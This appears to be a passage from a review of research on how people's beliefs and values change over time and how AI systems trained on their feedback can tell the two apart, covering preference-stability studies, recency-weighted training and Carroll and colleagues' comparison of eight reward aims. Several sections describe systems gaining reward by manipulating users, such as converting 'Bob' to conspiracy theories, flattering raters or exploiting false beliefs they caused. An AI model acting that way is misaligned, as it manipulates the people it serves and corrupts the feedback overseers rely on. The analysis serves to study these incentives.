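A rater who works with the same system for months will see it improve. Suppose a cautious action is worth 0, while a risky one brings either a success worth 10 or a failure worth −10. If the rater thinks the system succeeds half the time, the risky action is also worth 0, and by the logistic rule the rater prefers it in 50% of comparisons. Later the rater thinks the system succeeds 60% of the time. The risky action is now worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and the rater prefers it in 88% of comparisons. A system that assumed the rater still expected a 50% success rate could explain this shift only by changing its estimate of the rater's values. If it kept the value of success at 10, it would conclude that a failure was now worth −6 instead of −10, and so that the rater now minded failure much less.

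The same thing can happen with Alice. Suppose that a month later she rates the four stories again and doesn't notice the moral in story 2. Her values haven't changed, but she now gives it a 2 because she sees only the non-linear plot. The same rating made her tastes appear to reverse when she was in a good mood. A system that still used last month's model of her beliefs would wrongly conclude that she had come to like moral lessons.

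More ratings sometimes expose the error. If Alice also rates the story with nothing but a moral lesson, she will still give it −1, and no set of weights will fit all five ratings. A real change in how much she likes moral lessons would affect every story that has one, so the poor fit gives the system evidence that she misread story 2. This check fails when the change in belief also affects every story with a moral lesson. Suppose Alice gets better at noticing moral lessons and now sees twice as much moralising in every story. Her ratings will be identical to those of a child who sees as much as before but dislikes it twice as much.

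For detecting value change, a belief model's accuracy at any one time matters less than whether it tracks changes in the user's beliefs. Suppose the dinner user's concern for health stays at w = 2 while the risk they perceive rises from p = 0.2 to 0.3. A system that still assumes p = 0.2 will estimate that w has risen to 3. A system that always puts p at half its real level will estimate w at 4 in both periods, which is wrong but shows no change, because the error in p stays proportional.

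One way to keep up with evaluators' beliefs is to record what they have seen. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations and regularly showing them how the current version behaves. A developer who did this would know when each rater received new information, and could check whether the rater's preferences changed immediately afterwards.

### Following beliefs through a conversation

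A chatbot has much more evidence about a person's beliefs than a program watching a student cross a campus, because people often say what they believe. Researchers have started to test how well language models use such evidence. In *BayesBench* (2026), a model receives a user's film ratings one at a time, infers the user's type and predicts their rating of another film. The results show that models' running estimates can depart from rational updating in ways that the accuracy of the final answer doesn't reveal. This matters for long-run feedback because the system has to notice when a user changed, as well as describe them correctly at the end.

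The benchmark also asks models to predict how Reddit users judged personal disputes. Models that discussed a dispute with a simulated user were consistently more favourable to that user than models that only read the same evidence. An assistant with this bias might be slow to consider that its user's feedback is based on a mistake.

Testing such inferences is difficult because someone has to know what the person really believed. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), language models tracked the beliefs of two people during a search task and updated these accounts after every utterance. The researchers compared the accounts with those of human annotators, who could also see a video from the searcher's head camera and the map on the other person's screen. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether models can infer a user's unstated beliefs from conversation histories of different lengths, and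 uses another language model to grade the answers. Such a grader can recognise whether an account of someone's beliefs is plausible, but the account may still be false.

According to *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026), most tests of this ability use single scenes and don't examine how mental states change from one situation to the next. The paper also reports that models do worse than people, but the studies it cites for this date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models. Even a model that did well on all these tests might not be able to tell whether a user's beliefs or values had changed over a year.

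### Asking for reasons

Evaluators could also give a short reason with each rating. If Alice said she liked story 2 because it didn't preach, the system could infer that she had missed the moral and would not have to revise its estimate of her values. If she said she had started to enjoy stories with a lesson, the system would have good reason to revise that estimate.

Reasons can help even when they aren't perfectly reliable. Suppose the two explanations for Alice's new rating are equally likely at first, and that children who have missed a moral say something like "it didn't preach" 40% of the time, while children who have come to like morals say it 5% of the time. After hearing this remark from Alice, the system should put the probability that she missed the moral at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 89%.

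It also seems possible to sort ordinary explanations into beliefs and values. When Evans and colleagues classified participants' explanations of how the figures in their scenes behaved, most fitted one of the model's categories, such as a false belief that a shop was open or a preference for one shop over another. But the participants were explaining someone else's behaviour and had no need to justify themselves. Dandekar and colleagues came closer to collecting reasons from raters, but they asked for comments on the car's driving before the comparisons began rather than the reason for each choice.

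Raters may adjust their stated reasons to justify their ratings. A reviewer who has become less patient might say that the code has got worse. The system can check this by showing the reviewer code they rated months ago, without saying where it came from. If they now rate that code lower too, a decline in the code cannot fully explain their lower ratings, though they may have become better at spotting faults rather than less patient.

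## How people's judgements change over repeated sessions and years

A simple way to check whether people's judgements change is to ask them the same question again, for example by showing a reviewer code they have rated before. Researchers have done this with moral choices over days and with surveys of people's values over decades. No AI system was trying to influence the participants, so the results suggest how much people's feedback varies without that influence.

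### Choosing between kidney patients

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, in a changing order that made them harder to recognise. In the larger of two studies, the researchers analysed the answers of 52 people.

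When a pair of patients had an obvious answer, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. For three pairs that divided opinion, they departed from it 12% to 14% of the time. Haste was probably not the reason, because they took longer when they departed from their usual answer. They learned no new facts about the patients, since the descriptions stayed the same. But they may have changed their minds about what the facts implied, such as how well a very overweight patient would do after a transplant, and nobody asked them whether they had.

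The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible pairs of patients, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. Models of the same person disagree partly because 60 answers are too few to fit a model exactly. To measure that effect, the researchers simulated a judge who always followed the same rule, and found that models of this judge agreed 89% of the time. They took the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that real people change how they decide. But the simulated judge never answered at random, so the gap may instead come from people whose priorities stay constant but who sometimes give random answers.

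### A larger study

Keswani and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, repeated the experiment with more people. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions and 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart. The descriptions now covered eight details, including years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session again had 60 comparisons, and the six repeated pairs appeared twice in every session.

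For each repeated pair, a person's response stability is

response stability = times they chose the patient they chose more often / times they saw the pair.

Response stability is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a pair, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. Based on the averages for the six pairs, people departed from their usual answers 6% to 20% of the time. This measure makes people look slightly steadier than they are, because even random answers often favor one option by chance. Someone who saw a pair six times and flipped a coin each time would average 66%.

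Model stability measures whether people weigh the eight details in the same way from one session to the next. The researchers fitted a model to each session, applied two of a person's models to 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected for agreement by chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, model stability is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

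Model stability was lower for sessions further apart, but only slightly (a correlation of −0.12). This decline is still better evidence of real change than the changed answers are. If people had constant priorities and a constant amount of randomness, two sessions a week apart would agree as much as two sessions a day apart. But growing tired of the task could produce the same decline as a change in values.

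Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| | Steadier model | Less steady model |
|---|---|---|
| Steadier answers | 147 people | 49 people |
| Less steady answers | 55 people | 153 people |

The people with steadier answers relied more and more on the detail they considered most important. The 55 people kept using many details in much the same way. The 153 people also used many details, but the weights in the models fitted to their answers changed a lot between sessions. These changes may also be partly noise, since inconsistent answers make the fitted weights vary even if a person's priorities stay the same.

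The least steady people were also the hardest to predict. With a separate neural network for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 than for the 147. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was only 5 points, but this model made more errors for every group than the separate networks did. Random answers could explain the higher error rate, but not why, for the 153, models trained on one session usually became less accurate as more questions went by. This happened for three of the four sessions used for training.

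### Why the choices do not show the reason

The people who came to rely on fewer details may have been taking a short cut because they were tired, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers better. People who kept using many details may not have formed a view yet, or may have had a settled habit of considering each case afresh. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, do not show why someone changed, and that systems also need people's reasons.

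The researchers' own data show that people's stated reasons need careful interpretation. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each detail had influenced them. Those with the steadiest answers had the largest gap between their ratings and their choices, probably because they relied on few details but said that more had mattered. Because participants gave these ratings only at the end, the ratings could not show whether anyone's reasons had changed during the study.

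Repeating a question within a session can help measure noise. Suppose a participant chooses patient A over patient B 85% of the time. Two of their answers to this pair will differ about 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). If answers ten minutes apart and answers two days apart both differ at this rate, there is no sign of lasting change over the two days. If the rate rises to 40% for answers two days apart, something did change, but it could be a belief or a value.

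### Values over decades

Few studies have followed adults' values for longer than three years. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) analysed seven surveys of the same 1,599 Dutch adults between 2008 and 2020. Participants rated the importance of ideals such as freedom, pleasure and national security. The researchers grouped these ideals into nine values and checked whether the people who cared most about a value in one survey still did so in another. The average correlation was 0.53 between one survey and the next, and 0.44 over the twelve years.

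If real change had reduced the correlation to 0.53 in the two years that usually separated surveys, and had continued at that rate, it would have been about 0.02 after twelve years. So most of the drop must be noise or short-lived moods. A simple model separates the two:

correlation after t years = r × s^t,

where r is the share of the variation in answers that reflects lasting differences between people, and s is how well those differences persist from one year to the next. A correlation of 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve gives r = 0.54 and s = 0.983. On this rough estimate, nearly half of the variation in a single survey is noise, but the lasting differences would still have a correlation of 0.81 after twelve years.

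Values changed more among the young. The correlation between each person's rankings of nine values in 2008 and 2020 averaged 0.61, but only 0.48 for the youngest generation, who were 28 or younger in 2008. On average, this generation came to care less about excitement and social recognition and more about security and independence. The group had only 106 members, but random noise is unlikely to move a whole group in one direction, so this is fairly good evidence of lasting change.

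The survey is weaker evidence that the change was in values. Leijen and colleagues mention that the Netherlands had a mass shooting and growing fear of terrorism during these years. Someone who thinks attacks have become more likely may rate national security higher without caring more about safety. Answers can therefore also reflect beliefs, even in a survey designed to measure values.

In German data, people's answers also varied a lot over time but showed little steady trend. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years. Over 40% of all the variation was between the same person's answers in different years, which the researchers take as a sign that values keep developing. But steady trends explained only about 3% to 5.5% of the variation, and the rest could be temporary change or noise.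 Some averages did change. For example, the average importance of order, politeness and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, tested directly whether changes last. They compared two models of how a person answers the same question at time t:

active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

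settled disposition: y(t) = U + v(t).

Here v(t) is whatever influences the person at time t. Under active updating, each answer starts from the previous one, so a change lasts until a new influence shifts the answer again. Under a settled disposition, answers vary around a fixed level, U. Suppose someone rates a policy 3 and then 7. If they are updating, and new influences are as likely to push them up as down, the best prediction for their next answer is 7. If their disposition is settled, the prediction is the same as for someone who answered 7 and then 3.

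Kiley and Vaisey applied this method to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in a large American survey. Overall, the answers fitted settled dispositions better than updating, and most of the changes appeared to be short-term or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people and in public behaviour such as going to church. The method separates lasting change from noise, but it counts lasting change for any reason as "updating", so it does not separate changes in belief from changes in values.

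Short surveys may also miss the moments when people change most. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), the finding that lasting change is rare comes from short panels, while longer ones increasingly show change after major life events. An assistant therefore has more reason to suspect a change of values if the user who went off beef has just become a parent than if nothing much has happened.

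### Whether people see their own changes coming

A change that the user expected is unlikely to be learning about a fixed taste. But research on the "end-of-history illusion" suggests that a change that surprised the user may not be learning either.

In 2013 the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported six studies with more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some participants said how much their personality, values or tastes had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much theirs would change in the next ten. People of all ages predicted less change than people ten years older remembered. If people generally underestimate how much their values will change, many real value changes will surprise them.

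Critics object that the studies compared different people instead of following the same ones, and that memories of one's former self are unreliable. A third objection is that a person's best guess can hide the change they expect. Someone who rates the importance of pleasure at 5, and thinks the rating is equally likely to move to 4 or to 6, will give 5 as their best single guess for the future. That looks like a prediction of no change, although they expect to change by one point. An assistant should therefore ask users how far their preferences might move in either direction, as well as where they expect to end up.

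Newer research supports the idea that people underestimate how much they change, but it concerns personality. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90, and compared their answers with long-running surveys of 166,971 people. Participants thought personality traits change less than almost anything else on the list, but in the surveys these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction or income, and often more. Some expectations of stability may still be accurate. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open to experience over the past ten years but expected no further change. This roughly matches earlier findings that openness rises until adolescence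 and then levels off.

### Giving recent feedback more weight

One response to changing preferences is to trust recent feedback more. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, built this into direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a chatbot on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The standard method gives every comparison the same weight. Son and colleagues give a comparison made at time t a weight of

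γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, which they used in several experiments, the latest comparisons count in full and those made 14 steps earlier count about half as much.

One method for training chatbots on human feedback gives recent comparisons more weight. It was tested on comparisons spread over 100 time steps. In some tests, one reward model labelled the earlier comparisons and another, with different priorities, labelled the later ones. If the switch came at step 81, only 20% of the labels reflected the new priorities, but the weighting gave them about 65% of the influence. When the switch came late and the two reward models disagreed on most labels, the trained chatbot predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than with standard methods. In other tests, survey answers shifted gradually from American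 opinion to that of Germany, Japan or Brazil. The weighted method was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard ones.

No real person changed their mind in these experiments, and the latest preferences were correct by definition. Son and colleagues mention new information, social influence and cultural trends as causes of change, but their method does not distinguish between them.

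The dinner example shows how much the cause of a change matters. Suppose the user chooses beef at 65% of dinners for ten months and at 45% for the next two. A model that weights all months equally predicts 62%, while one that discounts older months by γ = 0.5 per month predicts 50%. The table compares these predictions with the user's informed preferences.

| What happened in the last two months | Informed preference for beef | Error with equal weights | Error with γ = 0.5 |
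|---|---|---|---|
| The user came to care more about health | 45% | 17 points | 5 points |
| A misleading article exaggerated the risk | 65% | 3 points | 15 points |
| The menu listed lentils first | 65% | 3 points | 15 points |

Recency weighting works well for the value change and badly for the other two. When nothing has changed, it also makes estimates less precise, because it makes less use of old data. With γ = 0.5, a year of dinners gives an estimate only as precise as three equally weighted months would. Keswani and colleagues similarly argue that reweighting suits legitimate changes and noise-resistant training suits random ones, so a developer needs to know how people are changing before choosing between them.

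The right γ depends on how fast preferences drift compared with how noisy the answers are. If a person's disposition is settled, old answers are as useful as new ones and γ should be 1. If the person updates and reports each new view without error, only the latest answer matters and γ should be close to 0. Between these extremes, if a preference drifts at random and every answer adds independent noise, the best γ for a long record satisfies

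(1 − γ)² / γ = variance of the drift per step / variance of the noise per answer.

The estimates from the Dutch surveys imply that the variance of a year's drift is about 1/25 of the variance of the noise in one answer. This gives a discount factor γ of about 0.82 per year, so an answer from three and a half years ago should still count half as much as one from today. Tastes in food or chatbot style may well drift faster than the broad values in these surveys.

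Developers would have to estimate the drift before setting γ. Son and colleagues' mathematical guarantee assumes that the total possible drift is known, and in one set of experiments they chose γ using the date of the switch. Developers working with real feedback don't know the total possible drift or the date of a switch.

Even the right γ for separating drift from noise would not protect an assistant from misinformation, because a misleading article can influence a user for months. To correct for this, the assistant would have to know that the user had read and believed the article, and then give less weight to the dinners that followed, however recent they were.

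## What a system should aim at when people change, and which aims reward influence

Giving recent feedback more weight helps a system keep up with its users, but if the system can affect their later preferences, it can also score well by making them easier to please. The strength of this incentive depends on whether the system aims to satisfy the preferences a person had at the start, has now or will end up with. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and conclude that each one either rewards influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be much use.

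### A model in which the person can change

The Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choices, and has five parts:

- states, which describe the situation outside the person;
- cognitive states, written θ, which cover everything inside the person that affects how they judge the system's behaviour;
- the system's actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and each next cognitive state after an action;
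- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state.

A reward function can rate any step, including those that happen while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, a sober person may have firm views on whether an assistant should help them email their boss when they are drunk.

A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Carroll and colleagues define R_θ informally as the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would produce if a developer ran it on the person in that state. If the method cannot tell a new belief from a new value, either one appears as a new reward function. The DR-MDP therefore describes how a system might change someone, but does not specify whether the change is in their beliefs or their values.

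When one way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the system should presumably behave that way. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases normatively ambiguous, because someone has to decide which reward function counts.

### How a system gains by converting Bob

Their main example is a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Doing so turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the system does nothing, he goes back to normal. Each version of Bob rates the two actions differently:

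| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, meaning Bob rates each step with the reward function he has at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100 because Bob does not yet want it. By the second, he is a conspiracy theorist and gives it 100. Over H steps, constant influence earns −100 + 100 × (H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10 × H.

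| Steps | Doing nothing | Constant influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, although he objects when it starts. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have a similar aim, because they usually count clicks and other engagement as they happen.

Concluding from these ratings that Bob is better off converted assumes that 100 means the same to both versions of Bob and that their ratings can sensibly be added up. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Bob could also exaggerate his ratings if he knew how the system would use them. He could rate his conversion at −10,000, and the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response.

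Real-time reward can even favour an action that every version of a person rejects. In another example, the original person scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and the changed person scores inaction 25 and influence 20. Both prefer inaction by 5 points. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains only because the changed person scores both actions higher.

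A designer might try to prevent this by using only the reward function Bob had at the start. If he starts out normal, the system leaves him alone. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will show him conspiracy theories indefinitely. If he later loses interest, it will convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because by then he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

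A system can also lock in people's preferences by keeping them from experiences that might change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which players come to enjoy whatever task they do. If a player at first likes only delivering plates, a robot that serves those initial preferences has a reason to stop the player from picking up an onion. Carrying the onion might raise the score, but the player might also start to enjoy it.

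### What separating beliefs from values would change

Diana's case has the same ratings and transition probabilities as Bob's. She is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and a digital personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired and welcomes once she has energy. Many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, but no rule based only on the mathematics of the two cases can treat them differently.

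A model with separate beliefs might be able to. Suppose both versions of Bob have the same values, given in this table (rounded), and differ only in how likely they think each theory is.

| | If the theories are true | If the theories are false |
|---|---|---|
| System shows them | 125 | −125 |
| System does nothing | −114 | 24 |

If Bob at first thinks the theories have a 10% chance of being true and later a 90% chance, these values produce exactly the ratings in the original example. A system that scored every step using accurate beliefs would assign −125 to showing him false theories and 24 to leaving him alone, whatever he currently believed. It would gain nothing by converting him, however far ahead it planned.

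This would not settle Bob's case if he had never believed the theories but had come to love the company of people who do. It would not settle Diana's case either, because her tiredness is not a false belief. Separating value change from belief change therefore removes some of the ambiguity but leaves the cases where values change.

Modelling beliefs separately is also not enough if the system serves the beliefs people actually have. The dinner user has a concern for health of w = 2 and correctly puts the risk from beef at 0.2, so beef scores 1.6. If the assistant convinces the user that beef is harmless, its apparent value rises to 2, but its real value to the user is still 1.6. An assistant that maximised apparent value would gain from this lie even though the user's values never changed. Carroll and colleagues suggest judging outcomes by correct beliefs to prevent this, but somebody then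 has to decide which beliefs are correct.

### What counts as influence

Any claim that a system influenced someone needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues compare the system's actions with doing nothing. The system influences the person if its actions change the probability of any sequence of cognitive states the person might go through. An aim creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for that aim influences the person.

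This definition includes side effects. If a developer rewarded a system for behaving as randomly as possible, and this happened to unsettle users, the aim would count as creating an incentive for influence. Some earlier definitions covered only cases where the system gains from changing the person. The broader definition makes sense for anyone worried about harm, since accidental changes can be harmful too.

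Influence also includes changes that most people would welcome. An assistant that corrects a user's mistake about red meat influences that user, because beliefs are part of the cognitive state. Whether influence is acceptable is a separate question, which Ammann tries to answer with the criteria of self-determination and the ability to turn back.

The comparison with inaction is hard to apply to some products because a video site, for example, has to show something first. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because they expect a site that ranks posts by users' votes to do this by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

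### How far ahead the system plans

Researchers have disagreed about whether systems should plan over longer or shorter horizons. Carroll and colleagues show that both sides can be right, because the horizon's length affects influence in three ways.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes ten conversations to change someone's politics, a system that trains on only five at a time cannot learn to do it.

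It can also make influence more worthwhile. In Bob's case, conversion earns the system 110 points less than doing nothing in the first step and 90 points more in each later step. Conversion is still 20 points behind after two steps, but 70 ahead after three.

But a longer horizon can also help a system account for later harms. Clickbait gets an immediate click but then makes users distrust the site, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. Longer horizons might also let a system learn to make its users addicted.

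They also prove a theorem about long horizons, for cases with a finite number of states, no randomness and two reward functions, where the person cannot change back. If the system can get a higher average real-time reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without doing so, then every optimal policy changes the person, provided the system plans far enough ahead. This is because the reward lost in making the change is fixed, while the gain grows with every step. A gain of only 0.1 per step would make up for a loss of 1,000 after 10,000 steps. The theorem is worrying for assistants that people may use for decades, although it does not show that influence will produce a lasting gain.

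When the gain from influence fades over time, influencing the person may be the better choice only at medium horizons. In one of their examples, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually becoming negative. Its total reward is higher only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a developer who tested the system at horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the problem.

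It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would keep watching during the whole session. Such a system seems to make one choice at a time, but if developers keep retraining it on the sessions it produces, and its predictions are accurate enough, it will eventually choose videos as if it had planned the whole session. Even a system with a short horizon can influence users. For example, a chatbot that tries only to win approval for its next answer can still flatter the user.

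### Eight aims compared

In this table, R_θ(t) is the rating the person would give step t if they were in cognitive state θ. The person starts in θ₀, is in θ_t at step t, and ends in θ_H.

| Aim | What the system maximises | Reason for choosing it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Sum of R_θt(t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to please |
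| Final reward | Sum of R_θH(t) | People judge best in hindsight | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
| Initial reward | Sum of R_θ0(t) | If later preferences don't count, changing them seems pointless | Can lock in old preferences, and can still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Sum of R_θ(t), averaged over the states the person would be in at step t without the system | Allows for changes that would have happened anyway | Gives up on helping people improve on those changes, and can still reward influence |
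| Constrained real-time reward | Sum of R_θt(t), using only policies that leave the person's development as it would have been | Rules out influence altogether | Often leaves little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | R_θt(t) for the current step only | A system that ignores the future has no reason to shape it | Still rewards influence that pays at once, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | Sum of R_θ*(t) for one chosen state θ* | One version of the person is the best judge | Somebody has to choose that version, and the system may still move the person away from it |
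| ParetoUD | No single sum: each R_θ must give the policy at least as high a total as inaction | No version of the person should be worse off because the system exists | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward is even more dangerous for Bob than real-time reward. If there is only one step, converting him makes him a conspiracy theorist who rates that step at 100, while doing nothing leaves him as he is, and he rates it at 10. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles aiming at final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters them or hides its faults can change how they judge it.

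The comparison is loose because raters often judge conversations they took no part in, and their ratings combine the judgments of many people in many cognitive states. A reward model trained on this mixture may represent no particular person, in which case it resembles a privileged reward that no one chose.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he will hate it if he becomes one. A system that serves his initial preferences encourages him to start writing and then keeps him writing, although he now rates every step at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the system he would have kept his ambition and continued to rate poetry highly. Real-time reward, which fails badly with Bob, does not lead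 the system to influence Derek.

ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It combines Pareto efficiency with "unambiguous desirability", which requires the system's behaviour to score at least as high as its absence under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it cannot improve for any version of the person without making it worse for another. For example, Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both think either is better than staying undecided. The system may therefore encourage either one.

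The same rule forbids converting Bob, because his original self objects, and nudging Diana, because her tired self objects. Each of the other seven aims can lead to behaviour that at least one version of a person considers worse than having no system.

The examples are small and invented, so they prove that each aim can fail but don't show how often it would. The aims fail even though the examples assume that the system already knows every reward function and how each action would change the person, so better methods of learning preferences would not be enough to remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

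### Preferences about one's own change

Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. Inaction always passes its test, because it cannot be worse than itself. The system can still choose to act, as Taylor's case shows, but the objection is strong wherever two versions of a person disagree sharply. Kanwal and Tran think influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so they want a system to take account of how people wish to change.

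People can have preferences about their own preferences. A user with health problems might ask an assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. The DR-MDP cannot directly represent this wish, because its reward functions rate what the system does but not the person's change from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people rate such changes directly.

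Adding the rating to the other rewards would protect Bob only over a small number of steps. Suppose he gives his own conversion an extra −1,000. Over H steps, constant influence then earns 100 × H − 1,200, compared with 10 × H for inaction, so influence earns more from 14 steps onward. Kanwal and Tran instead treat such preferences as limits on what the system may do while it pursues other goals. If the system may not convert Bob without his permission, his later satisfaction cannot justify breaking that rule.

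But people can change their minds about the limits too. The user who banned fast food may later ask the assistant to ignore the ban. The request could come from a craving, which the ban was meant to guard against, or the user's health may have improved. Always following the latest instruction would make the ban useless, but always following the earlier one would hold the user to a decision they may no longer agree with. Agreeing on a waiting period, say until the next morning, would give some protection against cravings while still letting the user lift the ban.

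A system could also make people stop minding that it changes them. Permission therefore matters most when someone gives it before the influence begins and understands what that influence may do. Bob might agree to see political videos without realising that they could make him a conspiracy theorist, and the system should not treat his agreement as consent to becoming one.

### The cost of mistaking one change for the other

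Which preferences a system should serve often depends on why they changed. If the user now avoids beef because of a misleading article, beef is still worth 1.6 and lentils 1 under the user's informed preferences. If the user avoids beef because they care more about health, beef is worth 0.8 and lentils 1 under those preferences. The table shows what the user loses at each dinner, judged by their informed preferences in each case.

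| | False belief | New value |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant treats the change as an error and serves beef | 0 | 0.2 |
| Assistant treats the change as a new value and serves lentils | 0.6 | 0 |

If q is the probability that the user's values changed, serving beef loses 0.2 × q on average and serving lentils loses 0.6 × (1 − q). On these figures, the assistant should keep serving beef unless it is at least 75% sure that the user's values changed.

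That conclusion leaves out the harm of overruling someone about their own dinner, which even a mistaken user suffers. If this harm is 0.6 or more per dinner, serving lentils is at least as good as overruling the user, however likely they are to be mistaken. The better response to a possible mistake is to give the user the evidence and let them choose. If reading it takes time and attention worth 0.1 and would correct a false belief, then over the next ten dinners, telling the user is better than silently serving lentils unless the assistant is more than 98% sure that their values changed.

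The two mistakes also become apparent in different ways. A user who keeps getting unwanted beef will probably complain, but an assistant that favors the user's old preferences may dismiss the complaint as another sign of the same error.

Mistaking a false belief for a new value is easier to miss. The assistant stops suggesting beef, the user is content with lentils, and each dinner seems to confirm the new taste, so the assistant has no cue to mention that the article was wrong. An assistant that aims at real-time or final reward is prone to this mistake. If it caused the false belief, it also gains from the mistake, as the system that converts Bob does.

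Neither label fits users who have not yet formed a preference. For them, Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system should keep showing new cases and align with the view they eventually reach. This is practical when the cases are hypothetical kidney patients. But a real patient who tells an assistant that they no longer want life-prolonging treatment may have misread a prognosis or may have changed what they want from the time they have left. Mistaking one for the other could be irreversible, so the assistant has good reason to check the patient's understanding before it acts on the request.

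### When everyone has an assistant

Mistakes about one person's values may matter more when everyone has an assistant. Tomašev and colleagues study this with the model in which an assistant pulls its user towards an outdated picture of the user's values. They call the strength of this pull "alignment strength" (α). It represents how closely the assistant's conversation follows its picture of the user, and therefore how much the assistant influences the user. Their simulations typically include 1,000 users, each with an assistant and values on 60 dimensions, 40 about society as a whole and 20 about a local community.

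They prove that when conditions change steadily, the total error of user and assistant rises with every increase in α. The table applies their equations to a single user, with their usual learning rates for users and assistants (k = 0.05 and λ = 0.1) and conditions that move by 0.002 per step. The last column describes recovery from a sudden change in conditions, after the initial adjustment.

| Pull of the assistant (α) | User's distance from the values that suit conditions | Distance between user and assistant | Steps for the user's remaining distance to halve |
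|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 89 |

The user's distance from suitable values grows sixfold from the top row to the bottom, but the distance between user and assistant stays the same. Because of the trust trap, users would keep relying on their assistants for more than 99% of tasks in all three rows. Flattery makes misfit even harder to notice. A distance of 0.5 between user and assistant would normally reduce use to 29%, but if flattery hid four fifths of the effect of this distance, use would fall only to 78%.

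In one simulation, a large, sudden change left a strongly influenced population (α = 0.5) far from suitable values, while a weakly influenced one (α = 0.1) recovered quickly. Tomašev and colleagues describe the strongly influenced group as trapped, but the simulation lasted only 120 steps after the change. Their equations imply that people would eventually recover if conditions then stayed the same, so "very slow to recover" may be a better description.

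An assistant can also hold people back by controlling what they learn about the world. In an extension of the model, users see conditions partly through the assistant's outdated picture. If half of what they learn comes this way, a user with α = 0.1 trails by 0.18 instead of 0.08. This extension is the closest the model comes to separating beliefs from values. The main version moves people's values towards whatever suits their conditions and does not distinguish learning a fact from coming to care about something new.

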